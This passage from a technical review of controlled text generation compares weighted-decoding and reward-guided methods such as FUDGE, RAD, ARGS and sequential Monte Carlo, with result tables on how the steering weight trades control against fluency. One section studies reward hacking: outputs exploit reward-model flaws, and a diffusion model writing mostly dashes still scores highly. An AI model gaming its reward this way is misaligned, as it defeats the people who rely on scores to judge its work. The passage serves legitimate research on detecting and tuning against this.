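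An automatic classifier judged whether each reply had the requested emotion or type of speech act, such as a question or a promise. The researchers had matched the systems on grammar, so the weight λ differed for each system.

| Method | Emotion, fixed | Emotion, ECO | Speech act, fixed | Speech act, ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 77.0% | 81.0% | 41.1% | 46.4% |
| Director | 79.9% | 82.8% | 71.0% | 71.6% |
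| DASC | 74.7% | 75.7% | 42.6% | 47.2% |

All six results improved, by between 0.6 and 5.4 percentage points, with almost no loss of speed. The gain for Director on emotion shrank as the model grew, from 2.9 points with 176 million parameters to 0.4 with 1.1 billion. With Llama 2, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, the gain was 0.2 points, or three more correct replies out of 1,286. Simply telling Llama 2 which emotion to express worked slightly better than Director with ECO weights (76.3% against 75.7%).

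The gains were larger on MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about booking hotels, trains and restaurants. When Llama 2's replies had to express an emotion and perform a speech act at once, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 65.8% for emotion and from 23.9% to 28.9% for the speech act.

Three experts rated Director's replies with and without ECO weights, using ten conversations for each emotion and each speech act. On a five-point scale, sensibleness rose from 2.75 to 3.15 for emotion and from 2.78 to 3.36 for speech acts. These ratings are better evidence about off-topic output than the automatic ones, because the experts judged whether a reply fitted the conversation as well as whether it was grammatical. In one exchange, an adviser tells a student to take two three-credit courses in the education department. Without ECO weights, Director gives a muddled reply about taking "two thirds of course".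 With them, it replies, "Thanks, I'll take that course." The experts did not rate the unsteered chatbot, so it is unclear how much ECO repaired the damage from steering.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from changing the weight between words. In a test with two attributes, using the model's entropy alone lowered emotion accuracy from 80.5% to 79.2% and speech-act accuracy from 60.7% to 58.6%, though its purpose was to protect fluency. The formula in *ECO Decoding* also applies a softmax to the probabilities before computing the entropy. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the softmax makes them nearly equal. With ten candidates and a softmax temperature of 1, one of the settings tested, the model's entropy can vary only between 2.23 and 2.30, and the effective weight by less than 1%. If the code follows the printed formula, much of the gain at that setting would have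 to come from the choice of λ.

### When the attribute does not suit the conversation

Director and DASC score each candidate word in context, but both still require tuning the weight. For Director, Arora and colleagues settled on an exponent of 5 for avoiding toxic replies, 1 for contradictions and 0.8 for repetition. In the toxicity test, quality fell steadily as the exponent rose. Zhang, Wu and Zhu found that a low weight was enough to control whether DASC asked a question, but controlling emotion required a higher one.

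With an exponent of 5, a chatbot using Director replied safely to 107 of 150 abusive messages in a human evaluation, compared with 54 for the unsteered model. In ordinary conversations, its replies overlapped with human replies about as much as the unsteered model's did. But its safe replies were sometimes generic or less connected to the message. When a user announced that they would stop editing Wikipedia and insulted an administrator, it answered, "Thank you for the offer", although the user had not offered anything.

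In their main experiment, Zhang, Wu and Zhu asked for the emotion of the real reply, which usually suited the conversation. They then took 100 conversations and requested each of eight emotions in turn, whether it fitted or not. Human judges scored sensibleness out of 4:

| Method | Sensibleness, suitable emotion | Sensibleness, imposed emotion | Requested emotion present when imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
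| Conditional training | 3.46 | 3.00 | 43% |
| DASC | 3.28 | 2.82 | 65% |
| Director | 3.26 | 2.27 | 62% |

All three produced less sensible replies, and Director's were often long, repetitive and illogical. Conditional training's replies stayed more sensible, partly because more than half of them did not show the emotion. Varying the weight cannot remove this conflict between showing the emotion and making sense. If fear has no natural place in a reply, a system will either leave it out or force it in and produce a strange reply. *ECO Decoding* reports no test with imposed emotions.

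### Raising the weight until the word appears

CAT-PAW waits for the model to leave an opening. Keyword2Text, by Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, does the reverse and pushes harder the longer a required word fails to appear. It gives each candidate a bonus for its similarity to the keyword:

bonus(word) = λₜ · max(0, similarity(word, keyword))

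λₜ = λ₀ · exp(c · s)

Here s is 0 just after the most recent keyword and rises to 1 when only enough space remains for the missing ones. At that point the weight becomes infinite and the system writes them. Once a keyword has appeared, its bonus stops, so the bonus cannot make the system repeat it, as happened with question marks in See and colleagues' chatbot. Words similar to a keyword also get a bonus, so the text can move towards the keyword's subject before the keyword appears.

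The speed of the increase depends on c. Pascual and colleagues say that any reasonably large value works and suggest 100. With c = 100, the weight in a 90-token text with five keywords would more than triple at every token, rising from 5 to about 170 in three steps. Each keyword would then appear almost immediately, but the gap between keywords in their sample texts can exceed ten words, so the experiments may have used slower growth.

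They tested the method on GPT-2 Large with five unrelated keywords per text, such as "guide", "jump", "eight", "row" and "settle". Repetition is the share of four-word sequences that occur more than once:

| Weight | Keywords included | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 34.6 | 2.4% |
| Fixed at 5 | 12.2% | 29.8 | 3.3% |
| Fixed at 10 | 72.6% | 44.8 | 8.7% |
| Fixed at 20 | 95.1% | 99.3 | 13.4% |
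| Rising from 5 | 100% | 58.4 | 3.5% |
| Rising from 20 | 100% | 235.8 | 10.6% |

The fixed weights show the usual steep rise, with most of the change between 5 and 10. Starting the weight at 5 and raising it gets every keyword into the text with much less damage than a fixed weight of 20. This is good evidence for changing the weight during a text, although the starting value still needs tuning. Pushing towards all five words at once was a mistake because it raised repetition to 30%. It also lowered perplexity to 39.7, so it would have looked like an improvement if judged by perplexity alone.

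In a study of ten news articles, the model received the first 30 words of each article and the keywords that people had assigned to it. Readers found the steered texts about as fluent and natural as unsteered ones. The paper's results section reports that readers also found the steered texts significantly more consistent and better overall, but its conclusion reports no significant difference. Because the keywords and the opening came from the same article, the steering favored words that already fit the context.

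A rising weight suits keywords because a program can check whether a word has appeared and then stop. Detecting when a reply has become friendly enough is harder. The story generator DOC, which also used a rising steering strength, needed two more models to detect when a passage was finished.

### Fixed positions and learned schedules

If the positions that can take an attribute word are known in advance, a program does not have to infer them from probabilities. Huang and Raza (2025), in *Semantic Fusion with Fuzzy-Membership Features for Controllable Language Modelling*, arranged this by inventing a tiny language in which every generated clause follows one template, as in "Carol finishes the model, extremely wonderful!" The system adjusts scores at the adjective and the final punctuation mark and, in the paper's fuller description, also at the word before the adjective.

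The system produced the requested sentiment and punctuation in all 400 trials. However, success was guaranteed because in these trials it removed every adjective of the wrong sentiment and set the punctuation by rule, so the result reveals little about a graded weight. Huang and Raza acknowledge that softer steering of natural text is harder, and they collected no human ratings. CAT-PAW has to estimate where the next adjective will be because ordinary text does not indicate this in advance.

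A program can also learn a schedule for the weight from results. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (Zhou and Van de Cruys, 2026) does this for diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. In these models, the weight multiplies the difference between predictions made with and without the instruction. A small controller picks one of 13 weights between 0 and 3, holds it for several rounds and then picks again. It receives a reward only for the finished text, because a half-masked sentence gives little indication of the final quality.

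Learned schedules balanced control and quality better than fixed strengths on three tasks: including given keywords, changing sentiment, and rewriting to a set length. The best schedule differed by task, so each task needs its own training and its own definition of a good result. Zhou and Van de Cruys chose not to tailor the schedule to individual inputs because the reward for a single text is too noisy to learn from. Their schedules therefore vary by task and stage of writing, but not from one user's message to the next.

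## Reward models as the steering signal in chat models

The operator of a chat model usually wants good answers rather than a particular topic or emotion, and neither a word list nor an attribute classifier can describe a good answer. A reward model comes closer, since it is a network that reads a text and gives it a numerical score for how well it meets some standard, such as helpfulness or safety. Developers often train it on pairs of replies to the same message, adjusting it until the reply that people preferred gets the higher score. They mostly use these scores to train chat models further, but the scores can also be used directly in the weighted-decoding formula.

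### Reward-Augmented Decoding

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, steered GPT-2 Large with a much smaller reward model, which they built from GPT-2 Small and trained on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. It gives every text a score between 0 and 1. Their method, RAD, takes the k most probable next words, attaches each one to the text so far and scores the k results. It then adds the weighted score to each word's logit, renormalises over the k candidates and samples:

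P′(word) ∝ exp(z(word) + β · r(text so far + word))

Here r is the reward and β is the weight. In the earlier restaurant example, suppose the reward is 0.5 with "served", 0.2 with "cold" and 0.9 with "delicious". At β = 5, "delicious" rises from 20% to 72%, while "served" falls from 50% to 24% and "cold" from 30% to 3%. RAD uses weights far higher than 5, probably because one word seldom changes the reward as much as in this example. If the rewards of two candidates differ by only 0.01, a weight of 100 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by 2.7.

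Like FUDGE's classifier, the reward model is trained on unfinished texts. It processes text strictly from left to right, so it can reuse its computations for earlier words and process only the new one. Deng and Raffel estimate that generating text with RAD takes 3.4 times as much computation as generating without it for GPT-2 Large, but only 3% more for LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters.

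With 20 candidates per step, the toxicity sweep on GPT-2 Large gave these results:

| Weight (β) | Prompts with a toxic text in 25 tries | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.7% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 7.6% | 12.5 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 13.1 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 15.9 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.76 |

Most of the reduction in toxicity comes at low weights, before most of the rise in perplexity. Increasing the weight from 100 to 300 removed almost no further toxicity but raised perplexity by nearly half. At a weight of 300, choosing from 50 candidate words instead of 20 raised perplexity from 20 to 33 and left toxicity unchanged.

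The sweep is better evidence than the paper's comparison with rival methods, which probably mixes perplexities measured in different set-ups. The comparison gives the same perplexity for DExperts as Liu and colleagues published, but less than half their perplexity for the unsteered model.

Sentiment was harder to control. With 50 candidates and a reward model trained on reviews, a weight of 10 made 87% of continuations positive after neutral prompts but only 22% after negative ones. Raising the weight to 60 increased these shares to 97% and 64% but more than doubled perplexity. As with DExperts, the higher weight made little difference after neutral prompts.

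### ARGS: preference scores in conversation

RAD's tests only continued given openings. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, applied a similar formula to conversation, using a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on good replies. They trained their reward model on about 112,000 pairs of assistant replies in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful and harmless one. It agreed with the crowdworkers on 75% of new pairs. ARGS scores the ten most probable words as

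score(word) = LM(word) + w · r(conversation so far + word)

and takes the highest, where LM(word) is the language model's own output for the word. A sampling version draws from the candidates instead.

This reward has no upper limit, unlike RAD's, and its scale comes from training on pairs of replies. If one reply scores 1 higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that it is preferred. RAD's weight of 100 and ARGS's weight of 1.5 are therefore not comparable.

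In the ARGS sweep, the average reward rose with the weight and then fell. Khanov and colleagues also measured how similar each reply was to the prompt, a rough check for off-topic output. Similarity held up at weights of 0.5 and 1 but declined when the weight was too large. They chose a weight of 1.5, which gave the highest average reward on their validation data. Compared with greedy search, this raised the reward from 5.73 to 6.87 and lowered similarity only from 0.544 to 0.526.

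ARGS is meant to raise the reward, but high weights lower it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term gains. ARGS picks the word that makes the unfinished reply look best, which need not lead to the best finished reply. Its reward model was also trained only on complete replies, so its scores for unfinished ones may be unreliable. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a later method, GenARM, as a way to avoid this problem, because GenARM's reward model scores each next token directly.

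Even at the chosen weight, some replies are repetitive. When the prompt was a question about winter gloves, the unsteered model's reply was that it did not understand the question. The ARGS reply was more useful because it recommended leather gloves, but it continued with seven sentences beginning "They are also" and called the gloves durable three times.

Choosing the weight by the reward model's score does not show whether that score still reflects the quality of the replies. As a separate check, Khanov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare replies to 300 prompts. ARGS won or tied 64% of the time against greedy search, but only 54% against top-k sampling. Two equally good systems would each win or tie at least half the time, so the second result shows no clear advantage.

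### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people want, so its highest-scoring replies include some that are good and some that it overrates. Stronger steering favours both. Over-optimisation begins when the overrated replies outweigh the good ones, so that the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's replies have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Up to 0.9, the score equals the reply's true quality. Replies above 0.9 exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worthless. Multiplying the probability of each complete reply by exp(weight × score) gives:

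| Weight | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

Quality peaks at a weight of about 2.5, and nothing in the score column marks the place.

*TESS 2* (2025) describes a diffusion language model steered by the gradient of a reward model. A weight of 0.25 raised the language model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, by three points. At much higher weights, it wrote mostly dashes, which still earned a high reward.

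Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) formally defined reward hacking in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their definition covers any method with a strength setting that, when raised, increases both the average score and the distance from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if true quality declines beyond some setting, which they call the hacking threshold, while the score and distance keep increasing.

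The paper covers three methods, all of which choose among complete replies:

- Best-of-n generates n replies and returns the one with the highest score.
- Soft Best-of-n picks one of the n at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score).
- Best-of-Poisson works like Best-of-n but draws the number of replies at random.

For Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, Khalaf and colleagues prove that true quality has at most one turning point as the setting rises. Despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the theorem allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

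Token-level weighting is not one of the methods covered. The theorem does extend to re-weighting complete replies by exp(λ × score), which resembles the formula in RAD and ARGS. But applying that re-weighting exactly, one word at a time, would require adding up the rewards of every possible continuation. RAD and ARGS score only the text so far, so they produce a different distribution. At high weights, ARGS also does not fit the definition, because its average reward falls. Over-optimisation can still affect token-level methods, but this proof does not establish whether or where it starts.

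### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune to find the threshold. It needs a sample of replies with two scores each, one from the reward model in use and one from a more trustworthy source, such as a reward model that takes too much compute to run every time. HedgeTune converts the first set of scores to percentiles, then solves for the setting at which true quality stops improving.

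For Soft Best-of-n, this is the λ at which the two scores are no longer correlated among the replies the system returns. A little more steering helps below this λ, because higher-scoring replies are still better on average, but above it they are worse.

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on 60,000 replies to a single prompt. They set the true scores equal to the reward model's scores, except among the highest-scoring replies, where they made the true score fall as the reward model's score rose. HedgeTune found the peak in true score for both Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson.

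In a more realistic experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts, and an established reward model supplied the "true" scores. The researchers trained much smaller, 44-million-parameter reward models to imitate its preferences. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Where true quality rose and then fell, an ordinary search over settings found the peak, and Soft Best-of-n with a tuned λ reached it without the later decline. In some runs the small model's scores conflicted with the true scores from the start, and the best setting was no steering. Because the true scores came from a reward model rather than from people, the experiment shows how one reward model departs from another.

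The same pattern appears in a more capable model. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, ran Best-of-n with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. As they raised n from 2 to 48, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then declined. Accuracy provides an independent check that ARGS's own sweep lacked.

### Reward guidance on newer open models

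*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) uses token-level rewards to make chat models follow their system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Its reward model is a small add-on that reads the system prompt separately from the conversation. It learned from 65,000 pairs in which the rejected reply was a plausible answer written for a different system prompt, so it had to judge how well a reply fit the prompt rather than its general quality. SyRuP also adds a contrast signal, the difference between each word's logit with the real system prompt and with a neutral one. It then picks the best of the ten most probable words.

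Kim and colleagues varied both weights on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on Multifaceted-Bench, which has 921 requests with detailed system prompts. Results were best at a reward weight of 0.05 and got worse at large values. The contrast signal helped up to a weight of 2 and slightly less at 3. The reward alone raised the score from 3.25 to 3.43, the contrast alone raised it to 3.68, and both together raised it to 3.95, so the contrast alone produced most of the combined gain.

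They then used the same weights on larger models. ARGS ran at a weight of 1 on the first three:

| Model | Unsteered | ARGS | GenARM | SyRuP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.74 | 3.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.81 | 3.86 | 4.08 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.91 | 4.00 | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.36 | – | 4.46 | 4.52 |

SyRuP's gain shrinks from 0.70 points on the smallest model to 0.16 on the largest. The largest had less room to improve, but the weights may also have suited it less well. In a Chinese multi-turn test, SyRuP followed more individual instructions than the other methods but did worse at achieving unbroken runs of successful turns. Kim and colleagues warn that the reward can still push a model towards high-scoring words, making its output less fluent or relevant.

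ARGS gave mixed results when Lin and Zhang reran it with a weight of 0.5 or 1, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.1% to 51.4% but lowered that of Llama 3.2 3B from 39.5% to 37.3%. The smaller model also had a weaker reward model, so its size may not be the reason its accuracy fell.

Two other recent methods change the formula. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, apply the reward to complete replies. Their system starts from the best of four initial replies, repeatedly rewrites the end of it, and accepts or rejects each new version according to the change in reward. It first rescales the rewards for each prompt by the average and spread of the four initial scores, so that a given weight has a similar effect on easy and hard prompts, though four scores give only a rough estimate of the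 spread. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the method raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without chat training, from 8.8 to 44.5.

*Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2026) addresses the boost that the usual formula gives to very unlikely words. In its most strongly damped version, the change in a rare word's log-probability is multiplied by roughly the word's own probability, so a word at 0.1% would stay at about 0.1% even with a bonus of 5. In tests with Qwen3-4B on two coding and two mathematics benchmarks, each with two ways of prompting, this version beat the usual formula in all eight cases. But the scores used for steering came from written feedback on earlier attempts, and nobody has yet shown the same benefit with a reward model.

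### Model size and the usable range

The evidence does not settle whether larger models tolerate a wider range of weights. The most direct test is Deng and Raffel's toxicity sweep on LLaMA, which used the same small reward model throughout:

| Weight (β) | Toxic, 7B | Perplexity, 7B | Toxic, 65B | Perplexity, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 21.2% | 12.9 | 21.5% | 10.4 |
| 100 | 7.2% | 15.1 | 8.1% | 12.3 |
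| 200 | 4.8% | 17.4 | 5.5% | 14.6 |
| 500 | 1.6% | 30.0 | 1.9% | 28.6 |

The 65B model tolerated steering no better than the 7B model, despite being nine times larger. At 500, perplexity was 2.3 times its unsteered value for the 7B model and 2.7 times for the 65B model, and the output of both lost variety to the same extent. The results for the 13B and 33B models were similar.

The same weight had much less effect on LLaMA than on GPT-2 Large. At a weight of 100, about 7% to 8% of LLaMA's prompts still produced a toxic text, compared with 0.5% for GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suggest that the reward model gives distorted scores because LLaMA splits text into different tokens. A high weight that looks tolerable on a new model may therefore just have less effect there.

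Small reward models can guide much larger language models. *UniARM* (2026) steers a 65B model with a guide trained on a 7B model, and *LLMdoctor* (2026) uses a 7B guide for models of up to 70B. These experiments compare guiding methods with each other and do not show how high the weight can go before the larger model's text deteriorates.

Results from activation steering suggest the opposite of the LLaMA sweep. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), GPT-2 produced almost entirely incoherent text at strengths of 1.5 and above, while Gemma, a newer model from Google, stayed mostly fluent as the strength increased. But the models differ in design and training as well as size, and a strength of 1.5 may not affect both equally.

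## Why one fixed weight fails across these cases

Word lists, classifiers and reward models score words in different ways, but all of them damage the text at a high fixed weight. One shared reason is that the weight acts at every word, while the user wants a property of the finished text, such as a mention of the sea somewhere in a paragraph.

### Asking for one word and getting fifteen

Suppose a text has 50 positions, and at each one the model has a 2% chance of writing a listed word, whatever it wrote before. About 36% of its texts contain no listed word. If the user discards those, the remaining texts contain 1.6 listed words on average. These are ordinary texts that happen to mention the topic, which is probably what the user wanted.

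A weight of 3 at every step raises the chance of a listed word from 2% to 29%, so the average text contains about 14.5 of them. A weight of 0.46 gives the intended average of 1.6, but a fifth of the texts still have no listed word. A weight of 1.55 lowers that share to 1% but raises the average to 4.4.

No fixed weight reproduces the filtered texts, because the right weight depends on what the model has already written:

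| Situation | Weight that reproduces the filtered texts |
|---|---|
| No listed word yet, 50 positions left | 0.46 |
| No listed word yet, 25 left | 0.96 |
| No listed word yet, 10 left | 1.8 |
| No listed word yet, 2 left | 3.9 |
| No listed word yet, 1 left | Infinite |
| A listed word has appeared | 0 |

Keyword2Text roughly follows this pattern, raising the weight until the keyword appears and then dropping it, which may be why it did much less damage than a fixed weight of 20. A schedule set in advance would not be enough, because the right weight at position 41 is either 1.8 or 0, depending on the text so far. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit for methods that change a model's activations. Even a separate adjustment at every position cannot, in general, produce the distribution specified by the reward.

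For topic control in FUDGE, Yang and Klein set the condition that the rest of the text should contain four words drawn at random from the list. Their λ of 4 is this number of words. They applied the condition to the rest of the text rather than the whole text so that the output would stay on topic after it first reached the topic.

### When classifier weighting is exact

A classifier can supply the changing weight if it forecasts how the text will turn out. Write F(text) for the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given its beginning. The exact rule for the next word is

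P(word | text so far, attribute) = P(word | text so far) · F(text so far + word) / F(text so far)

Over a whole text, the system multiplies one such fraction per word. Each numerator cancels the denominator of the next step, so only the last numerator and the first denominator remain:

P(text | attribute) = P(text) · P(attribute | text) / P(attribute)

This is Bayes' rule for the complete text. Rescaling at each step introduces no error, because a correct forecast equals the average of the forecasts one word later. The products for all candidate words therefore add up to F(text so far), which is what the formula divides by.

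In the example with 50 positions, the forecast produces the weights in the table. With ten positions left and no listed word yet, F is 1 if the next word is on the list and 0.17 if it is not. The ratio is 6, and its logarithm is 1.8.

The result holds only when the exponent λ is 1. Suppose half of a model's film reviews begin with "Honestly" and half with "Overall". Of the reviews that begin with "Honestly", half are clearly positive and get a classifier score of 1, and half are clearly negative and get a score of 0. Every review that begins with "Overall" is lukewarm and scores 0.5. The forecast is 0.5 for both openings.

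A user who dislikes the lukewarm reviews raises λ to 5. If the system multiplied the probability of each complete review by its score to the fifth power, 94% of its output would be positive reviews beginning with "Honestly". But the system works word by word, and its forecasts for the two openings are equal, so it still chooses "Overall" half the time and would do so even with λ at 50.

The difference comes from the rescaling. With λ = 5, the total that the system divides by is 16 times as large, relative to the forecast, after "Honestly" as it is after "Overall". Dividing by it removes the whole advantage that the positive reviews should have had. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for sampling temperature, where the exponent applies to the model's own probabilities. Word-by-word and whole-text sharpening agree only if the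 product of these totals is the same for every text. In practice, according to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), whole-text sharpening favours a word with a few very probable continuations, while word-by-word sharpening favours a word with many improbable ones.

An exact word-by-word rule exists for λ = 5, but it needs a classifier that predicts the average of the final score's fifth power, which is 0.5 after "Honestly" and 0.03 after "Overall". A user who changes λ but keeps the same classifier is therefore using the wrong forecast, which is why Yang and Klein left λ at 1 for verse and translation.

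The other requirement is a correct forecast, which off-the-shelf classifiers do not provide, as *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) points out. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) show what happens without one. They had a model continue "The Fed says" and blocked every token that would make a word longer than five letters. The model wrote "it will take at least 12 more meet", because "meet" was allowed but the natural continuation, "meetings", was not.

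The forecast also has to suit the particular model. Yang and Klein trained their verse and topic classifiers on ten million texts written by GPT-2, so the classifiers learned how GPT-2 finishes a text. They trained their formality classifier on an existing dataset, whose sentences may not resemble the translation model's output.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured how much the training method matters. They steered GPT-2 Medium towards one-star reviews beginning "I bought this" and estimated the KL divergence, in both directions, between the steered texts and the exact target. FUDGE's training method gave divergences of 1.01 and 0.77, and a new method that compares samples from the target with samples from the current forecast lowered them to 0.55 and 0.47.

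Reward models trained only on complete replies, such as the one in ARGS, have the same weakness. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proposes training them on partial replies too, each labelled better or worse according to the reply it came from. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores a partial reply by its best possible completion. This method would correctly prefer "Honestly" to "Overall". But it also gives an opening a high score when its best ending is one the model would hardly ever write, so a large weight can lead to very unusual text.

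### Carrying several drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo methods correct word-by-word errors by writing several drafts at once. Each draft has a weight of its own, which is a running measure of how far the word-by-word rule has undercounted or overcounted it. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Extend every draft by one token, using the word-by-word rule.
2. Multiply each draft's weight by the correction for that step.
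3. Draw a new set of drafts at random in proportion to the weights, so that promising drafts are copied and poor ones disappear.

In the film-review example, the correction is the factor of 16 that rescaling removed. Drafts beginning with "Honestly" get 16 times the weight of those beginning with "Overall", and the redraw restores the 94% share for "Honestly". In Lew and colleagues' example, a draft ending in "meet" loses weight because few of its likely continuations are legal. Their system produced sentences such as "Is this the top of a wave or just the start?"

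Beam search also keeps several partial texts, but it looks for the most probable ones. Lew and colleagues found that, with a wide beam, the best completion of "The Fed says" was "no". That completion was improbable, but each longer sentence was even less probable.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested the method on several tasks. In one, Llama 3.1 8B read a description of a block-stacking problem and had to write the goal in a formal planning language. A grammar checker ruled out invalid tokens at each step. For an additional check, the researchers simulated a known correct plan and tested whether its outcome matched the goal that the model had written. The methods that weight drafts used ten of them:

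| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.3% |
| Grammar at each step | 8.6% |
| Grammar, drafts weighted only at the end | 8.3% |
| Grammar, drafts weighted and redrawn during writing | 40.1% |
| The same, with the simulator added | 41.9% |

The grammar was the same in every steered row, so most of the gain came from abandoning poor drafts early. With 50 drafts and the grammar alone, accuracy reached 59.5%. The gains were much smaller on database queries, where the grammar alone gave 55.9% word by word and 59.6% with redrawing. These tests also use formal languages with a yes-or-no rule, so they show the value of correcting word-by-word choices but not how the method handles tone or relevance in conversation.

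Redrawing takes almost no time, and the simulator added about 0.011 seconds per token. Most of the added computation comes from generating the drafts, since ten drafts require about ten times as many tokens as one. Deng and Raffel estimated that steering a single text from LLaMA 65B with GeDi or DExperts adds only 1% or 2% to the computation.

The number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the word-by-word distribution and the target. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) identifies a related problem, weight degeneracy, in which a few drafts hold nearly all the weight. A good forecast reduces the need for drafts. When Zhao and colleagues used a learned forecast to choose each word, redrawing the drafts neither helped nor hurt.

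*Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses this approach to follow a reward without training the model, and *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses it to control grammar in small models. But the method only samples more faithfully from the target the user sets. If a reward model scores some bad replies too highly, a high weight makes those replies part of the target, and better sampling will produce them more reliably.

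### How forced words attract more of the same

The calculation with 50 positions assumed that the words are independent. In practice, each listed word makes the next one more likely, as PPLM's collapsed samples suggested.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the tendency to repeat in a transformer with 750 million parameters. They gave it the same sentence over and over and recorded the probability of each token. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable the second time the sentence appeared than the first. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions and then levelled off. The effect was stronger for sentences that had a higher probability to begin with.

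Larger models have the same tendency. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated "Answer is A" to LLaMA 7B, and the probability of "A" rose from 3% to almost 100%. Repeating a single token among otherwise random ones was enough to make that token more likely, and the effect grew with model size. In Wikipedia, a word becomes more likely to recur the more often it has appeared, so a model that learns ordinary text well also learns this pattern. It helps when a model has to follow the format of worked examples.

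A steering weight multiplies odds that repetition has already raised. Suppose listed words start with 2% of the probability and, to use an invented figure, each one that appears doubles the odds of another:

| Listed words so far | Share without steering | Share at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 13% |
| 1 | 4% | 23% |
| 2 | 8% | 38% |
| 3 | 14% | 55% |
| 4 | 25% | 71% |

With a weight of 2, about one word in eight comes from the list at the start. After three listed words have appeared, more than half of all words come from the list at the same weight. Steering also makes the first listed word appear sooner, after about eight words on average instead of 50. This may be why early random choices decided whether PPLM's potato texts collapsed.

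The sampling method affects how easily a loop starts. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found strong self-reinforcement when the system always took the most probable token, and less when it sampled at random. Researchers still disagree about the cause. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), some trace loops to repetition in the training text and others to mechanisms inside the trained network. Either way, a system can limit the feedback by weakening the push after the attribute has appeared, as PPLM does when it stops changing the activations after 20 tokens.

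Activation steering methods can also adjust their strength to the input. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the strength according to how far the input lies within the model's internal distribution of the data, which avoided collapse in the paper's experiments.

### Why tuning by metric misleads

Tuning a weight automatically requires a metric to optimise, and several common metrics improve as the text gets worse. In Yang and Klein's fantasy test, a weight of 4 worked, but optimising for the count of listed words or for perplexity would have led to a weight of 32, and optimising for Dist-1 would have led to a weight of 1 or 2.

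Yang and Klein rejected the share of listed words as a measure of success because a model can score highly by just repeating the list. They counted related words and scored grammar with a classifier, which detected damage that perplexity missed. On the seven main topics, plain weighted decoding scored 0.59 for grammar, compared with 0.81 for the unsteered model, even though weighted decoding had slightly better perplexity.

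Automatic measures can also give good writing poor scores. As a playful reference point, the same study scored the closing couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets. They had worse perplexity than couplets completed by FUDGE (333.8 against 70.9) and a worse grammar score (0.29 against 0.44). The program that checked metre, rhyme and sentence endings did not recognise older pronunciations or dropped syllables, and it passed 45% of Shakespeare's couplets and 44% of FUDGE's.

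A classifier gives high scores to any text that it wrongly identifies as having the target attribute, so using a second classifier for evaluation helps only if the two make different mistakes. In the translation test, Yang and Klein trained the steering classifier on sentences about entertainment and music, and the evaluation classifier on sentences about family and relationships. They compared their method with a rewriting system that was also trained on the entertainment sentences, and the evaluation classifier still gave that system's inaccurate translations a near-perfect score.

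Relevance scores have a similar flaw, since the similarity that See and colleagues measured kept rising while people felt less listened to.

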